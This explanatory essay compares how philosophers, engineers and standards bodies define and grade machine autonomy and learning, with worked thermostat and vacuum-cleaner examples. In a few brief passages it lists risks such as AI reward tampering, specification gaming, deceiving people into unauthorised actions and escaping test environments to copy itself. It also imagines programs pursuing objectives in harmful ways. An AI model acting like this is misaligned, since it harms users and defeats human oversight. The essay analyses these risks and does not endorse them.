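# Adaptive autonomy in machines: how autonomy is graded, what learning adds, and whether learning leads to self-improving AI

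## What do autonomy and learning mean when said of a machine?

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to do its work without a person directing each step. Robot vacuum cleaners, self-driving taxis and software agents all have some of it. In adaptive autonomy, the machine also learns on the job. People give it its goals, and it uses its own experience in operation to change the rules that produce its behaviour. The idea draws on robotics, machine learning and philosophy. It matters beyond those fields because a machine that changes its own rules might improve them, and might then become better at making the next change. Whether that happens is hard to discuss without clear terms, and people regularly confuse two meanings of "autonomy".

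### Independence and self-rule

The word "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law". According to Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, it began as a political term for a city's ability to make its own laws, and Immanuel Kant later made it a property of rational persons. Philosophers have kept that sense. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) describes autonomy as the capacity to decide by oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be, and gives the example of an agent that decides to devote its efforts to knowledge or to justice.

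Engineers use "autonomy" in a weaker sense than philosophers do. Totschnig observes that in robotics and AI, an autonomous machine is one that operates independently of human guidance, and everyone assumes that its goal is already fixed. A self-driving car's goal is to get from one place to another safely and efficiently, and calling it autonomous means only that it can work out how to do so in the traffic it meets. The standards body BSI (2024) defines autonomy purely as a scale of human oversight and control and doesn't mention who sets the goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* explains that this engineering sense is relative and comes in degrees, whereas the philosophical sense is the basis for responsibility and personhood. A machine can therefore have considerable technical autonomy without raising any question of whether it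 is to blame for what it does.

A roboticist who calls a planetary rover autonomous and a philosopher who denies it may agree on every fact about the rover, because the roboticist is talking about who steers it and the philosopher about where its purpose came from. Pim Haselager examined this mismatch in a 2005 paper, which the blog post *Autonomy* (2007) summarises. In his working definition, drawn from robotics, autonomous agents operate "without recourse to an outside designer, operator or controller" while handling unpredictable events. Philosophers object that this leaves out the reasons for acting, since programmers supply all of a robot's goals. Roboticists can ignore this objection and keep building robots. Some philosophers ignore it too, because they think free choice of goals is an illusion even in adult humans.

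Haselager asked what makes a goal a system's *own*. If a robot regulates its energy level, its success as a system depends on doing so, and on his account that goal belongs to the robot even though the robot is not free to drop it. But a designer may have given the machine that goal, even if it matters to the machine's continued functioning, so owning a goal in Haselager's sense still falls short of choosing it.

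Official definitions disagree on whether an autonomous system can change its own goals. Under ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, a system is autonomous if it can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without outside intervention, control or oversight. The German engineering academy acatech uses the word only for systems that reach a predetermined goal on their own, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology likewise has operators, or other systems, assign the goals. bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute, compares these definitions and notes the contradiction. A taxi that drives itself wherever the passenger asks would be autonomous under acatech's definition but not under ISO/IEC's.

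Some writers would rather not call machines "autonomous". The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) recommends "independent", which carries less moral weight. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) warn that using human terms for technical functions leads people to confuse descriptions of what a machine does with claims about how it ought to be treated. Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, goes further and calls the robot that proactively determines its own behaviour "probably a total anthropomorphic myth". She also reports pilot results in which making a robot's workings transparent helped people understand it better and led them to see it as less autonomous. These preliminary results suggest that some of the autonomy people see in a machine may come from not knowing how it works.

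### Automation

Automation means carrying out a task by rules fixed in advance. Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, distinguish it from autonomy by its limits. An automatic system can be extremely sophisticated, but it cannot learn or set new goals, and it can adapt to its surroundings only if a programmer has written explicit instructions for them. It performs a limited set of precise tasks under at least some supervision, and its behavior is highly predictable unless it breaks down. Their example is a driverless subway.

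Reversing each item on the list gives their first sketch of an autonomous machine. It learns from its context, doesn't need constant supervision, can pursue fairly general goals, and is rather unpredictable, especially before it has learned how to act.

Automatic machines often run from start to finish without human intervention, so its absence is not enough to make a machine autonomous. Airbags and fire alarms, which bidt cites as examples, work this way, and so do lifts. The Royal Academy of Engineering classes lifts as automatic and reserves "autonomous" for systems that are adaptive and learn. Other engineers require less. In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz contrast a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time with one that senses how brown the bread is. The first is automated, but on the view of autonomy they describe, sensing a change in the environment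 and acting on it is enough to make a machine autonomous.

They also mention a clothes dryer that adapts its heat to the moisture it senses. The everyday word "adapt" is misleading here, because the dryer always uses the same rule to set its heat from the moisture, whereas a machine with adaptive autonomy changes the rule itself.

### Learning, in one small machine

A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner repeatedly chooses whether to stay on a patch of floor or move on to the next. Its manufacturer has given it the goal of picking up as much dust as possible on each battery charge. Moving on collects 0.25 grams on average. To estimate how many grams staying would collect, the program multiplies a dust sensor reading *d*, between 0 and 1, by a stored number *w*. If *w* × *d* is more than 0.25, the machine stays; otherwise it moves on.

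That mapping from what the machine senses to what it does is called its policy, and the number *w* is called a weight. A large neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has billions of weights in many layers. They also determine the output, and training adjusts them too.

Suppose *w* starts at 0.2. On a dirty patch where *d* is 0.8, the program predicts 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 grams, and the machine moves on. In fact it would move on from every patch, since even the highest reading yields a prediction of only 0.2. To find out whether its predictions are any good, it has to try the other option now and then. On one such trial it stays at the dirty patch and collects 0.6 grams, so the prediction was 0.44 too low. A learning rule, the procedure by which experience changes the policy, now applies:

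new *w* = old *w* + 0.5 × error × *d* = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.8 = 0.376

From then on the machine stays wherever the reading is above roughly two thirds. Changing one number has changed its behaviour, but its goal and learning rule are the same as before.

The manufacturer might run thousands of such updates in test rooms, which is called training. It then copies the final weight into every machine and sells the machines. The period of use that follows is called deployment. The manufacturer can switch the learning rule off before the sale or leave it running in the customer's home, and no one could tell which from the machine's behaviour on the first day.

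Two families of machine learning methods matter most here. Supervised learning starts from examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of floors marked "clean" or "dirty", and the learning rule adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels. People thus supply both the task and its solutions. In reinforcement learning, which the vacuum cleaner uses, people supply a numerical reward, and the system learns how to obtain it by trying out actions and shifting its policy towards those that earn more.

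Pianca and Santucci write that in reinforcement learning a machine can work out how to reach a goal independently of humans, but the goal still comes from outside. They also describe intrinsically motivated learning, which challenges this limit. A robot with no specific task explores according to a criterion such as novelty, or improvement in its own skills, and finds and selects its own tasks. Pianca and Santucci count this as a first concrete case of artificial autonomy, but a programmer still wrote the criterion. The tasks that the robot selects are instrumental goals, which are steps towards something else. Its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, is still the instruction to be curious. Totschnig makes the same point about software agents that set their own agenda of goals according to a preference ordering that someone else gave them.

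In *Autonomy*, Wheeler draws on the philosopher Margaret Boden to explain why learning counts towards autonomy even when a machine's goal stays fixed. For a machine, self-government means control over its own behaviour, and learning shifts part of that control from the designer's original program to the machine's own history. Suppose one of two identical vacuum cleaners goes to a house with three dogs and the other to a tidy flat. If both keep learning, a year later they will respond differently to the same patch of carpet. Their design is the same, so the difference must come from what happened to each machine. This control is never total. Wheeler compares it to a footballer bending a free kick in the wind, where the kick is still his even though he can't control the wind.

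### Autonomy and capability

A strong chess program can beat nearly everyone but has very little autonomy. It returns a move when given a position, and a person decides when to play and what to do with the result. A cheap robot vacuum can have more autonomy. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe one that learns a map of the room by moving around it, periodically checks for dust and turns itself on or off accordingly. They treat learning and autonomy as separate dimensions of agency, along with planning, goal-directedness and others, so a system can be high on one and low on another. An extreme case is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It is highly capable, but people do not usually call it an agent because it takes no actions beyond prediction.

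AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, is a harder case. It reached championship level in chess and Go by playing against itself, without human-designed input, and Chai and Railton see real autonomy in that. They have a point, but the independence was in how the program learned, and it didn't extend beyond the games.

Goodrich and colleagues have a way to put numbers on the distinction. They take every course of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit, from any starting state, and call this set its behaviour potential, *BP*. The courses that pass through a goal state form its success potential, *SP*. The ratio of their sizes is what they call fulfilment:

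fulfilment = |*SP*| / |*BP*|

A fulfilment of 1 means that the robot always succeeds without help. A thermostat with a powerful enough air conditioner and enough time scores 1, even though it can only switch the cooling on and off. War on the Rocks' *Secret Agent Man* similarly argues that a handful of simple, human-written scripts, left to run without an operator, is already autonomous in more than one way.

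The ratio also depends on more than the program's cleverness. Goodrich and colleagues simulated a robot that had to cross a walled grid, and computed the best policy for each set of conditions. When the robot moved in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time, fulfilment was low, because the narrow passages made hitting a wall too likely and the best policy kept the robot near the start. Fulfilment was high at 90 per cent reliability, but in that case they also allowed more time and gave more weight to distant rewards, so reliability may not explain the whole difference.

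### A working vocabulary

Three terms cover the range from unsupervised operation to self-rule. A system has operational autonomy if it pursues given goals without continuous supervision, using rules it does not change. It has adaptive autonomy if it pursues given goals and uses its own experience in operation to change the rules or parameters that produce its behaviour. It has full autonomy if it sets or revises its own final goals.

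| | Source of the final goal | What changes during deployment | The vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | People | Nothing in the rules | Follows a set route on a timer |
| Operational autonomy | People | Actions vary with the situation; the rules stay the same | Uses its dust sensor, with *w* frozen at the factory |
| Adaptive autonomy | People | The policy | Goes on updating *w* in the customer's home |
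| Full autonomy | The system | The final goal | Gives up collecting dust for an end of its own |

This is only a working vocabulary. "Adaptive autonomy" has no agreed definition, and Pianca and Santucci found that none of the many published scales of autonomy is generally accepted. The similar term "adjustable autonomy" usually refers instead to arrangements that let a person and a machine pass control back and forth. The line between automation and operational autonomy is also blurred for simple machines, since a browning sensor is enough to make a toaster operationally autonomous.

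The word "full" needs the most care because its meaning varies. In medical robotics, "fully autonomous" can mean that no human is needed during the procedure, and car makers use the phrase in much the same way. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) applies it to AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight, combining the two root senses. A driverless taxi may therefore be fully autonomous by its manufacturer's definition but have only operational autonomy in the terms above. In 2022, Pianca and Santucci called the capacity to set one's own final goals entirely hypothetical. Chai and Railton are slightly more guarded in the July 2026 update of their paper, writing that the goals of AI agents are for now "mostly" specified by the humans operating them.

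## How have people graded machine autonomy?

Most of the many scales of machine autonomy measure one of two things. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, reviewed the literature and found that it addresses both who does what and how much freedom the machine has in doing its part. Oversight scales measure who does what, and a system rises on them as the person does less. Self-change scales concern the system's own make-up, and a system rises on them when it starts, for example, to learn, alter its own structure or choose its own objectives. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) had already made much the same distinction, between an agent's dependence on others and its ability to generate its own goals.

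Simmler and Frischknecht call their two axes "automation" and "technical autonomy". By automation they mean handing over work to a machine, whether or not the machine follows fixed rules. They point out that other writers use the two words interchangeably or put them on a single scale, as the US road safety agency did in 2013 with a scale that ran from "no automation" to "autonomous". A single scale can miss differences between self-driving cars. Driving is fully automated in two cars that need no human intervention, but one may run on software that always responds in the same way to the same information, while the other learns from its journeys and exchanges data with other systems.

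### Oversight scales

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the classic ten-level oversight scale in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the version most later authors quote, the computer gives no help at level 1. It offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

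Simmler and Frischknecht's automation axis has only five steps: the machine offers options, acts after approval, acts unless someone vetoes, acts and then tells someone, or acts without telling anyone. They illustrate the range with a diagnostic program, which might only suggest possible illnesses when a physician enters the symptoms, or might choose one diagnosis and order the medication itself.

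The most familiar scale of machine autonomy is the one for cars from the engineering association SAE. It runs from 0, where the driver does all the driving, to 5, where the car needs no driver. Joseph Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization* (2018) treats it as a measure of how far the machine has replaced human help, with each lower level requiring more assistance from the driver. The paper calls level 5 "full autonomy", but it is full only in the sense that the car needs no human oversight.

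Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, took the same approach to AI agents, which are programs that use one or more AI models to act in an environment such as a computer desktop. They define five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To make the roles comparable, they keep the model, tools and request the same at every level. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

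A user who acts as an operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any point. A consultant comments on the plan and the drafts, which the agent then revises, but can't take over. An approver has to step in only when the agent reaches an obstacle or a consequential action, for instance a page that requires a password. An observer can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch.

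Feng and colleagues' levels differ only in the user's role, so they regard autonomy as a design decision, which a developer can make separately from how capable the agent is. However, the test they propose for assigning levels partly measures capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen success rate, the testers add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passes. The least involvement that suffices determines its level, so a more capable agent, which needs less help, gets a higher one. If a developer set a poor agent to run entirely alone, its users would only observe, which would make it level 5 by design. But it would need a lot of help to pass the test, which would place it near the lowest level.

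None of these levels depends on learning. Feng and colleagues mention that an agent whose user acts as a consultant may need a "training period" to find out what the user knows and prefers, but this training doesn't change the agent's level.

### Self-change scales

Zeigler (1990) proposed an early self-change scale in *High autonomy systems*, an engineering paper on designs that combine control theory with AI. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* lists the scale's three levels: a system at level 1 achieves objectives set for it, a system at level 2 can adapt to changes in its environment, and a system at level 3 can develop its own objectives.

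Zeigler's three levels look like operational, adaptive and full autonomy, but the middle one is broader than adaptive autonomy. As worded, it includes both the moisture-sensing clothes dryer, whose rule never changes, and a robot vacuum cleaner that keeps learning in the customer's home.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* prefers Zeigler's scale to a six-level scale for vehicles because only Zeigler's covers machines that develop their own objectives. But the paper's definition of full autonomy also requires a lack of responsible oversight, which is a condition from the oversight scales. It also argues that lethal autonomous weapons at level 2 would already be an existential threat if nobody responsible oversaw them. If that is right, a machine's level alone is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

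Simmler and Frischknecht's autonomy axis is more exact. It rests on four yes-or-no questions:

- Can a user or observer trace how the system gets from an input to an output?
- Does the same input always lead to the same output?
- Can the system learn from its experience?
- Can it expand its original input, for instance by cooperating with other systems or gathering data from new sources?

At level 1 everything is traceable and predictable, as in a simple calculator. At level 2 the output still follows strictly from the input, but nobody can fully trace how, for instance because the system weighs many factors against each other. At level 3 the output itself becomes uncertain. At level 4 the system learns. A level 5 system learns and is also open, like a learning program that gets new material from an internet database.

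Oddly, under this ordering, adding a random number generator to a level 2 system moves it up to level 3, because one of the examples for level 3 is a chance factor that a programmer builds in to vary the output. Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach (2021), in *Autonomy in AI Systems*, cite a warning by Johnson and Verdicchio that seems to apply here, that the "autonomy" of a chess program may be no more than pseudo-random numbers that make it vary its strategy. Simmler and Frischknecht chose this ordering because they want to capture how people perceive a machine and assign responsibility for it, and they observe that we tend to call something autonomous when we can't trace what it does. Bryson's pilot results, in which people saw a robot as less autonomous once its workings were transparent, are consistent with that observation.

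A harder problem is that the scale has levels for only five of the sixteen possible combinations of answers to its four yes-or-no questions. The vacuum cleaner with a single adjustable weight fits none of those levels, because it learns, yet anyone with a log of its updates could trace every decision. Simmler and Frischknecht hold that nobody can completely track a system once it learns. That is plausible for a network with billions of weights but not for every machine that learns.

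*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) adapts this scale for systems built on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a broad range of tasks. It replaces openness with two properties, cooperation and self-modification, and adds a sixth level for "autopoietic" systems, which can replicate themselves without human aid or modify their own components and structure. "Self-modification" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. If a system changes its own weights, that counts as adaptability, at level 4.

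Gipiškis and colleagues' list of levels probably contains a slip. It describes level 2 as non-transparent and levels 3 to 6 as transparent, whereas Simmler and Frischknecht describe every system from level 2 upwards as non-transparent. Gipiškis and colleagues don't mention the difference. Taken literally, their list puts the one-weight vacuum cleaner at level 4 and has no level for an opaque neural network that learns in use.

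Gipiškis and colleagues assign risks to the levels and claim that each level has all the risks of those below it, plus more. Misuse is possible from level 2. Adaptable systems bring reward tampering and specification gaming, in which a system scores well by means that its designers did not intend. Cooperative systems might deceive or persuade people into unauthorised actions, and autopoietic ones might escape a closed test environment and copy themselves. This is a useful checklist, but the risks don't always accumulate in this order. A model can learn to game its objective during training and keep doing so after the developer has frozen the weights, which would put the risk at level 2 or 3. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine using fixed code, so it has one of the defining abilities of level 6 without the learning that belongs to level 4.

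Walsh and colleagues avoid the ordering problem by not ranking anything. They sort autonomy by the part of the system in which it occurs, under four headings:

- **Data.** The system decides when to update its data, finds new sources, or converts data that arrives in an unexpected form. A stock-control program that contacted credit bureaus on its own to learn more about a shop's customers would have autonomy over its sources.
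- **Model.** The system adjusts its parameters in response to errors, or switches to a different type of model altogether.
- **Decisions.** The system carries out its decisions without a human step in between.
- **Objectives.** The system sets specific objectives under a broad goal that its designers have coded in.

This typology covers both families, because learning from one's own errors comes under the model heading and autonomy over decisions is an oversight measure. Autonomy over objectives is less than full autonomy, since people still set the broad goal, but it can produce results that nobody wanted. Walsh and colleagues imagine a tax-planning program meant to minimise payments that decides to stop filing returns, and an electricity-grid program that discovers it can save energy through rolling blackouts.

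They are much more relaxed about a system that changes its own parameters. Their example is a program that forecasts demand for a factory and revises its model as the data change. They see no major consequences to fear as long as someone has set a maximum and a minimum for production. They worry more about a change of model type, as when a recruitment program moves from a decision tree, which a company can explain in court, to a neural network, which it can't. The reassurance about parameters may hold for a small forecasting model. But in a large neural network the weights determine nearly everything the system does, so changing them can change its behaviour as much as replacing the model would. In the factory example, the limits on production provide the safety, and they would do so with any type of model.

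| Scale | What rises with the level | Form | Where learning enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | The computer's share of deciding and acting | 10 levels | Nowhere |
| SAE driving levels | How far the car drives without a driver's help | Levels 0 to 5 | Nowhere |
| Feng and colleagues | How little the user has to do | 5 user roles | Nowhere |
| Simmler and Frischknecht, automation | How little say or knowledge the person has | 5 levels | Nowhere |
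| Zeigler | Ability to adapt and to develop objectives | 3 levels | Level 2, which also admits adaptation without learning |
| Simmler and Frischknecht, autonomy | Opacity, unpredictability, learning, openness | 5 levels | Level 4 |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | The same, with openness divided into cooperation and self-modification | 6 levels | Level 4 |
| Walsh and colleagues | Nothing; the types are unranked | 4 headings | Under "model" |

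### Two systems in reverse order

Two hypothetical systems show how much a machine's grade depends on the scale used. One is a coding agent built on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. A company gives it a list of faults in a program and leaves it to work for a day. The agent has a copy of the code and no internet connection. Staff can read its log or switch it off, but they can't redirect it. At the end of the day it delivers its repairs and a report. Its weights are frozen, and it keeps no memory from one run to the next.

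The other system recommends videos on a website. Every hour it calculates new weights from the past hour's clicks. An engineer looks at the test results and approves or rejects each update, and the site keeps using the old weights until she approves new ones. The task to grade here is keeping the recommendations up to date.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the coding agent is at level 5 because its user is an observer, and the recommender is at level 4 because a person has to approve each consequential step. On Simmler and Frischknecht's automation axis, the order is the same but the gap is wider. The coding agent is at level 4 because it acts and then informs a person, and the recommender is at level 2 because it acts only after approval.

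Their autonomy axis ranks the two systems in the opposite order. Nobody can fully trace how either system gets from input to output. The same input can also produce different outputs, because the language model chooses its words partly at random and the recommender's weights keep changing. But the coding agent starts each day unchanged by its earlier work, so it does not count as learning and stays at level 3. The recommender learns from its own operation, using only data from its own site, so it is closed and belongs at level 4.

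| | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Automation (Simmler and Frischknecht) | Autonomy (Simmler and Frischknecht) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 5, observer | 4, acts and then informs | 3, indetermined |
| Recommender | 4, approver | 2, acts after approval | 4, adaptable |

The coding agent has operational autonomy and the recommender has adaptive autonomy, even though the coding agent works with far less supervision. An unsupervised agent can do damage for a day before anyone checks its work, while a recommender can drift for months through updates that each looked harmless when the engineer approved them. She has to approve 24 updates a day, and Feng and colleagues list "rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents whose user is an approver. If she stops reading the test results, the recommender keeps its official level but loses most of the oversight that the level implies.

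Small changes to a system can also make it hard to grade. If the company gave the coding agent access to the web, the agent would become open without becoming adaptable, and Simmler and Frischknecht have no level for that combination. If the agent kept notes from one day to the next, people could reasonably argue that it had begun to learn.

### Standards and law

Neither the recommender nor the coding agent is autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989, because neither can change its own domain of use or goal. The recommender changes only its weights. Gipiškis and colleagues report that the standard also has an oversight scale with six degrees: no automation, assistance, partial automation, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. SAE's driving levels have nearly the same names. A fully automated system can perform its entire mission without external intervention. This may well describe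 the coding agent, but it doesn't make the agent autonomous. Gipiškis and colleagues cite the ISO/IEC definition as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight, but the definition also requires that a system be able to change its domain or goal. The standard covers learning during operation under a separate term, continuous learning.

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's introductory text describes autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that allows a system to change while in use. The Act therefore treats oversight and self-change separately, as Simmler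 and Frischknecht recommend. It requires some autonomy, but the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Both the coding agent and the recommender meet this definition.

The definition mentions levels of autonomy without numbering them, and one of the Act's best-known thresholds is based on training computation instead. As Gipiškis and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That number is easier to check than a level of autonomy, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps learning while in use.

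American agencies have also treated learning as optional. *Systems Engineering of Autonomy*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, defines autonomy as the capability to sense and operate in an environment with some independence, and adds that an autonomous system may have adaptive capabilities but doesn't need them. DSIAC uses the term "No True Autonomy Fallacy" for repeatedly raising the standard a machine must meet to count as autonomous. NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) lists learning and adapting as one function among many, not as a level that a system reaches. In *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, the control engineer Panos Antsaklis goes further and defines and measures autonomy by the goals a system can achieve under uncertainty, whatever means it uses. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reserves "autonomous" for systems that adapt and learn, is in the minority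 here.

### Do levels mislead?

Some critics would give up levels altogether. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating levels of autonomy and adopt a framework with several facets. In 2013 Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that autonomy has more than one dimension, because a machine's ability to manage without help is different from its freedom to direct itself. An organisation can give a machine more or less freedom than it can handle, and a single number would not show the mismatch.

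A single grade for a whole system also averages over its tasks. The recommender needs approval to change its weights but not to choose a viewer's next video, so on Simmler and Frischknecht's automation axis it is at level 2 for updating and level 5 for choosing videos. An overall grade of 3 or 4 would describe neither task. The same problem arises with a robot that plans a route well but can't open a door.

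Numbering the levels also suggests that higher is better, an idea Feng and colleagues explicitly reject. They say that observer-level agents may carry more risk than benefit in most cases. A scale that measured teamwork instead of oversight would put both a machine that does everything and a machine that does nothing at the bottom, because neither works together with a person.

People who design scales concede much of this. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) proposes six levels but describes autonomy as a continuous scale. Simmler and Frischknecht admit that their yes-or-no questions simplify properties that come in degrees, and that the number of levels is a matter of precision and convenience. They argue that managers and lawyers, who have to make decisions about machines without being engineers, get more use from a scale they can apply than from an exact description they can't. They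 also say that their levels don't settle whether a task is suitable for a machine, which people have to judge separately. Their practical argument seems a fair defence of rough scales, but not of putting oversight and self-change on the same scale.

Regulation makes a scale of autonomy more necessary, because a rule has to apply to some systems and not to others. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. Other developers could check the certificate before connecting their own agents to the certified one. This would help them avoid a team made up entirely of level 1 agents, all waiting for instructions, or of level 5 agents that barely communicate.

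Each certificate would apply to one technical specification and one operating environment. If either changed, the developer would have to renew it, perhaps by a faster procedure when the change was small. This would work well for the coding agent, whose weights don't change after the test. The recommender gets new weights up to 8,760 times a year, and Feng and colleagues include the AI model in the specification, so on a strict reading its certificate would be out of date within the hour. If updates to the weights didn't count as a change, the certificate would stay valid while the recommender's behaviour moved further from what the testers had seen. Because updates would soon replace the policy that the testers examine, a workable certificate for a learning system would probably have to cover its learning rule and set limits on its behaviour, like the maximum and minimum in Walsh and colleagues'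 factory.

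## What separates adaptive autonomy from weaker forms?

In adaptive autonomy, people set the goal and the machine's own experience in operation changes its rules. A clothes dryer that adjusts its heat to how damp the clothes are does not qualify, because its rules stay the same, although it does qualify for Zeigler's middle level. A program that a developer trained and then froze does not qualify either, because its rules changed only before release. A system that replaced its own final goal would have full autonomy instead.

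Writers on autonomy disagree about whether these distinctions matter. Some hold that a machine becomes more autonomous as its behaviour depends more on its own experience and less on its designer. Others judge autonomy by what the machine achieves without help, and treat learning as one of several ways to achieve it. A household thermostat is a simple example of where the two views agree and differ.

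### A thermostat in five versions

A family wants the living room at 20°C by seven every morning.

Version 1 follows fixed thresholds. A timer starts it at 6:30, and it then switches the heater on when the room falls below 19.5°C and off when it rises above 20.5°C.

Version 2 uses feedback, so it gives more heat when the room is colder. It multiplies the gap between 20°C and the room temperature by a preset number, the gain. With a gain of 0.5 kilowatts per degree, the heater gives 2 kilowatts at 16°C and half a kilowatt at 19°C. The output changes from minute to minute, but the gain stays at its factory setting, whether the heater is in a draughty cottage or a new flat.

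Version 3 also learns how long the house takes to warm up. It starts with an estimate of 30 minutes and therefore switches on at 6:30. On the first morning the room takes 50 minutes, and the family is cold until 7:20. The thermostat then corrects half the error:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (observed time − old estimate) = 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 40 minutes

The next day it starts at 6:20 and is 10 minutes late. The estimate rises to 45 minutes and then to 47.5, so the delay halves each day. If the family later installs better windows and the warm-up time drops to 30 minutes, the same rule lowers the estimate.

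Version 4 also adjusts its correction rate, which is fixed at one half in version 3. When its estimate is wrong in the same direction two days in a row, it multiplies the rate by 1.5, up to a maximum of 1. When the direction changes, it halves the rate. After the first late morning its estimate is 40 minutes, as in version 3. After the second, the rate is 0.75 and the estimate is 47.5. After the third, the rate reaches 1 and the estimate is 50. Version 4 corrects its estimate faster than version 3, but it also reacts more strongly to a single unusual day. If someone leaves a window open and warming up takes 70 minutes, version 4 allows 70 minutes the next day, while a version 3 that had settled at 50 would allow 60.

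Version 5 drops the goal of having the room warm by seven and adopts another, such as minimizing wear on the boiler, that nobody asked for and that serves nothing people did ask for. The last condition is needed because a thermostat can change its target temperature without changing its final goal. Antsaklis describes a smart thermostat whose goal is comfort with minimum energy use. It uses occupancy sensors, so residents don't have to change the setting whenever they leave or come home. If it turns the heating down in an empty house, the lower temperature is only a means to the goal it already had.

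Version 3 is the first with adaptive autonomy, because it is the first whose behaviour changes lastingly in response to the house. Version 4 also has adaptive autonomy. It changes part of its own learning rule, but still to serve the same goal. Version 5 would have full autonomy. Versions 1 and 2 are near the blurred line between automation and operational autonomy, and stricter writers would call both automated.

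### Control that comes from experience

In their widely used AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived. By that criterion, the 50 minutes the thermostat learned adds to its autonomy, but the 30 minutes set at the factory does not.

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) include three abilities in their account of what an agent is. Interactivity is changing state in response to a stimulus, autonomy is changing state without one, and adaptability is changing the "transition rules" by which state changes. Version 1 of the thermostat has the first two, since it reacts to the temperature and its timer starts it without an outside prompt. Version 3 is the first to have adaptability. Their "adaptability" is therefore their closest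 equivalent to adaptive autonomy, and their "autonomy" is much weaker.

They add that a system has these abilities only relative to a level of abstraction, meaning a way of describing the system. The family sees the heater start at 6:30 on Monday and at 6:20 on Tuesday in the same weather, so for them the rule has changed. An engineer who can read the thermostat's memory might say that the rule was always "start at seven minus the stored estimate", and that only the stored number changed. Both descriptions are accurate. This is a problem for any definition of learning as a change of rules, because almost any machine looks adaptive to someone who can't see one of its variables. For example, with the room at exactly 20°C, even version 1 sometimes heats and sometimes doesn't, depending on which threshold it passed last.

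The definition therefore needs a fixed point of view, and the designer's is the most informative. The designer specified both values of version 1's on-off setting, which lasts only for the current heating cycle. The warm-up estimate carries over from one morning to the next, and its value comes from experience with the house. A reasonable convention is to count a stored quantity as a parameter of the policy if experience sets it and it outlasts the episode that set it.

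Some controllers fall on the border. Engineers often add a running sum of past errors to a device like version 2, so that the room settles at 20°C rather than slightly below. The sum is part of the current episode if it starts from zero every morning, but if the thermostat keeps it overnight, the controller has begun to learn, though only a little.

Boden (1993), in *Autonomy and Artificiality*, gives a richer account, which starts from two intuitions that pull in opposite directions. One is that a creature has little autonomy if its surroundings determine its every response. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon described an ant's winding path in this way, as a series of simple reactions to whatever lay in front of it. The other intuition, common among the roboticists of the time, is that a robot following a plan someone worked out in advance is a mere puppet. Boden reconciles the two by treating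 autonomy as a matter of degree, with three aspects of control:

- how far past experience shapes the inner mechanisms that come between the surroundings and the response;
- how far those mechanisms are self-generated and not imposed from outside;
- how far the system can reflect on them, or selectively modify them, in the light of wider interests or the problem at hand.

In *Autonomy*, Wheeler compares these aspects to the axes of a three-dimensional space in which every machine has a position. Version 3 is a short way along the experience axis, because its past sets one number. It is hardly any distance along the self-generation axis, because the designer chose to include a warm-up estimate and left only its value open. Version 4 has a trace of the third aspect, since it selectively modifies a mechanism that directs it, but nothing in it resembles reflection. Boden observes that many people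 consider conscious deliberation the most important part of human autonomy, and finds that the AI methods closest to biology do not help explain it.

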